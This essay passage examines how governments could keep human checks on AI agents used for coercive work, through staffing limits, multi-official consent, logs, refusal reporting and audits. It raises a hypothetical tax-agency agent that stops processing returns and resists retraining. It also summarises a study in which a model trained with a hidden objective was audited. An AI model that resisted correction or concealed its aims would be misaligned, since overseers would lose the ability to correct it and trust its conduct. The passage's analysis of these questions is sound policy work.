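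Legislatures also have a better claim than a company's staff to decide what a government's agents must refuse. People across the political spectrum have complained about the values that developers build into models. In 2024, for instance, Google's image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers when users asked for pictures from 1943. A legal standard would answer part of this complaint, but the developer would still have to decide, or have someone decide, whether the agent reads a statute by its words or by its purpose. In a close case, that choice may determine whether the agent refuses. In the United States, Congress would also have to override the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic.

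### Correcting a model that refuses

An AI agent at a tax agency might wrongly conclude that a new tax is unconstitutional and stop processing the returns. The government has to be able to correct the agent, but if the agent also believed that retraining it would be illegal, it might try to prevent that. An AI that resists correction whenever it thinks it is right could be more dangerous than an obedient one. Anthropic says Claude may decline to take part in something but should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. These limits apply even if Claude has strong evidence that the people giving it orders have taken control illegitimately, in which case it should withdraw its help and otherwise stay passive.

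While nobody can verify an AI agent's judgment, it seems right that the agent should not resist retraining. But this rule also helps a usurper, who can usually retrain the agent without much difficulty. Better training does not solve this problem, because an agent that resisted only usurpers would have to recognize them reliably, and the government would have to trust it to do so. It therefore matters a great deal who can retrain the agent and whether they need anyone else's permission.

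### Keeping people in place

A government could avoid these difficulties by not using AI agents for coercive work. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they have three doubts: citizens would lose faster and cheaper services, officials may need AI to supervise the AI that companies use, and foreign rivals might use such agents anyway. The first doubt is much stronger for pension claims than for arrests, and a country could fully automate its pension office while still requiring human police officers to make every arrest.

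Other proposals would allow agents but keep some people whose cooperation a leader needs. They restore different parts of what made human refusal effective.

| Safeguard | Does the leader need someone's cooperation? | Can they see the wrong? | Can they afford to refuse? | Are they hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum human staffing | Yes | Partly, if they are on the scene | Only with legal protection | Yes, if nobody can quickly reassign their machines |
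| Consent of several officials | Yes | Only if they see the evidence and the purpose | Yes, if the leader cannot dismiss them | Yes, if the leader cannot choose substitutes |
| Logs open to courts and legislatures | No | Yes, but often afterwards | Not directly | No |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Only if use depends on passing | They can see the model's flaws, not a later order | Yes, if the leader cannot dismiss them | Yes, if the law names the auditor |

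Forethought recommends spreading control among junior officers, and a staffing rule could do this by limiting each officer to 20 armed drones. An army with 2,000 drones would then need 100 officers, and an operation that needed 60% of the drones would fail if 41 officers refused. But the limit would offer little protection if headquarters could transfer a refusing officer's drones to someone else within a minute, because a general would then need only a few willing officers. Officers who sit in a distant room watching a summary on a screen may also not recognize an illegal operation until it is over. Requiring an officer to attend every arrest in person would be expensive, but it would let that officer see whom the machines were taking away.

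When only a few officials must consent to an order, it matters more who they are. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile. This guards well against one officer going mad, but neither officer knows why the president gave the order. A judge deciding on a search warrant is in a better position, because the police must explain in writing what they are looking for and why. Federal judges also have life tenure. A law could require a judge's approval before agents detained a legislator or collected files on other judges. The government might still look for a compliant judge, but assigning judges at random would make that harder. The law could let agents act first in an emergency and seek approval within a few hours, but a coup might succeed in that time.

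A log of every instruction, action and refusal would let courts and legislators connect small tasks that looked harmless separately. This would mainly restore knowledge of what was done, often too late for anyone to refuse. It could still deter a minister who expects the other party to read his instructions after the next election. The agency that uses the AI agents should not hold the only copy. The log would contain much private information about citizens, so courts would need rules about who may search it.

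Refusals should probably be reported to an outside body immediately, as Forethought recommends for requests to help with a coup. If an inspector general hears within minutes that an agent refused to read judges' messages, the aide who gave the order knows that trying another agent may create evidence against him. But agents that refuse too often would overwhelm the inspector general with false alarms.

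Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried a version of an audit for hidden loyalties in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The aim was artificial, and someone planning a coup would take more care to hide a model's real aim. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who can only chat with a government's model might miss a great deal.

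The government could also alter the model after it passes an audit. To detect this, auditors could keep a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone retrains it, and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in use. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which AI chips would run only agents that a certifying body had approved. This would work only if the chips were secure and the government had no others that could do the job. It also depends on who certifies the agents. If the president's own appointee could approve a retrained model alone, the president could still remove his agents' refusals. Requiring a court or a legislative committee to sign as well would let another branch block the change.
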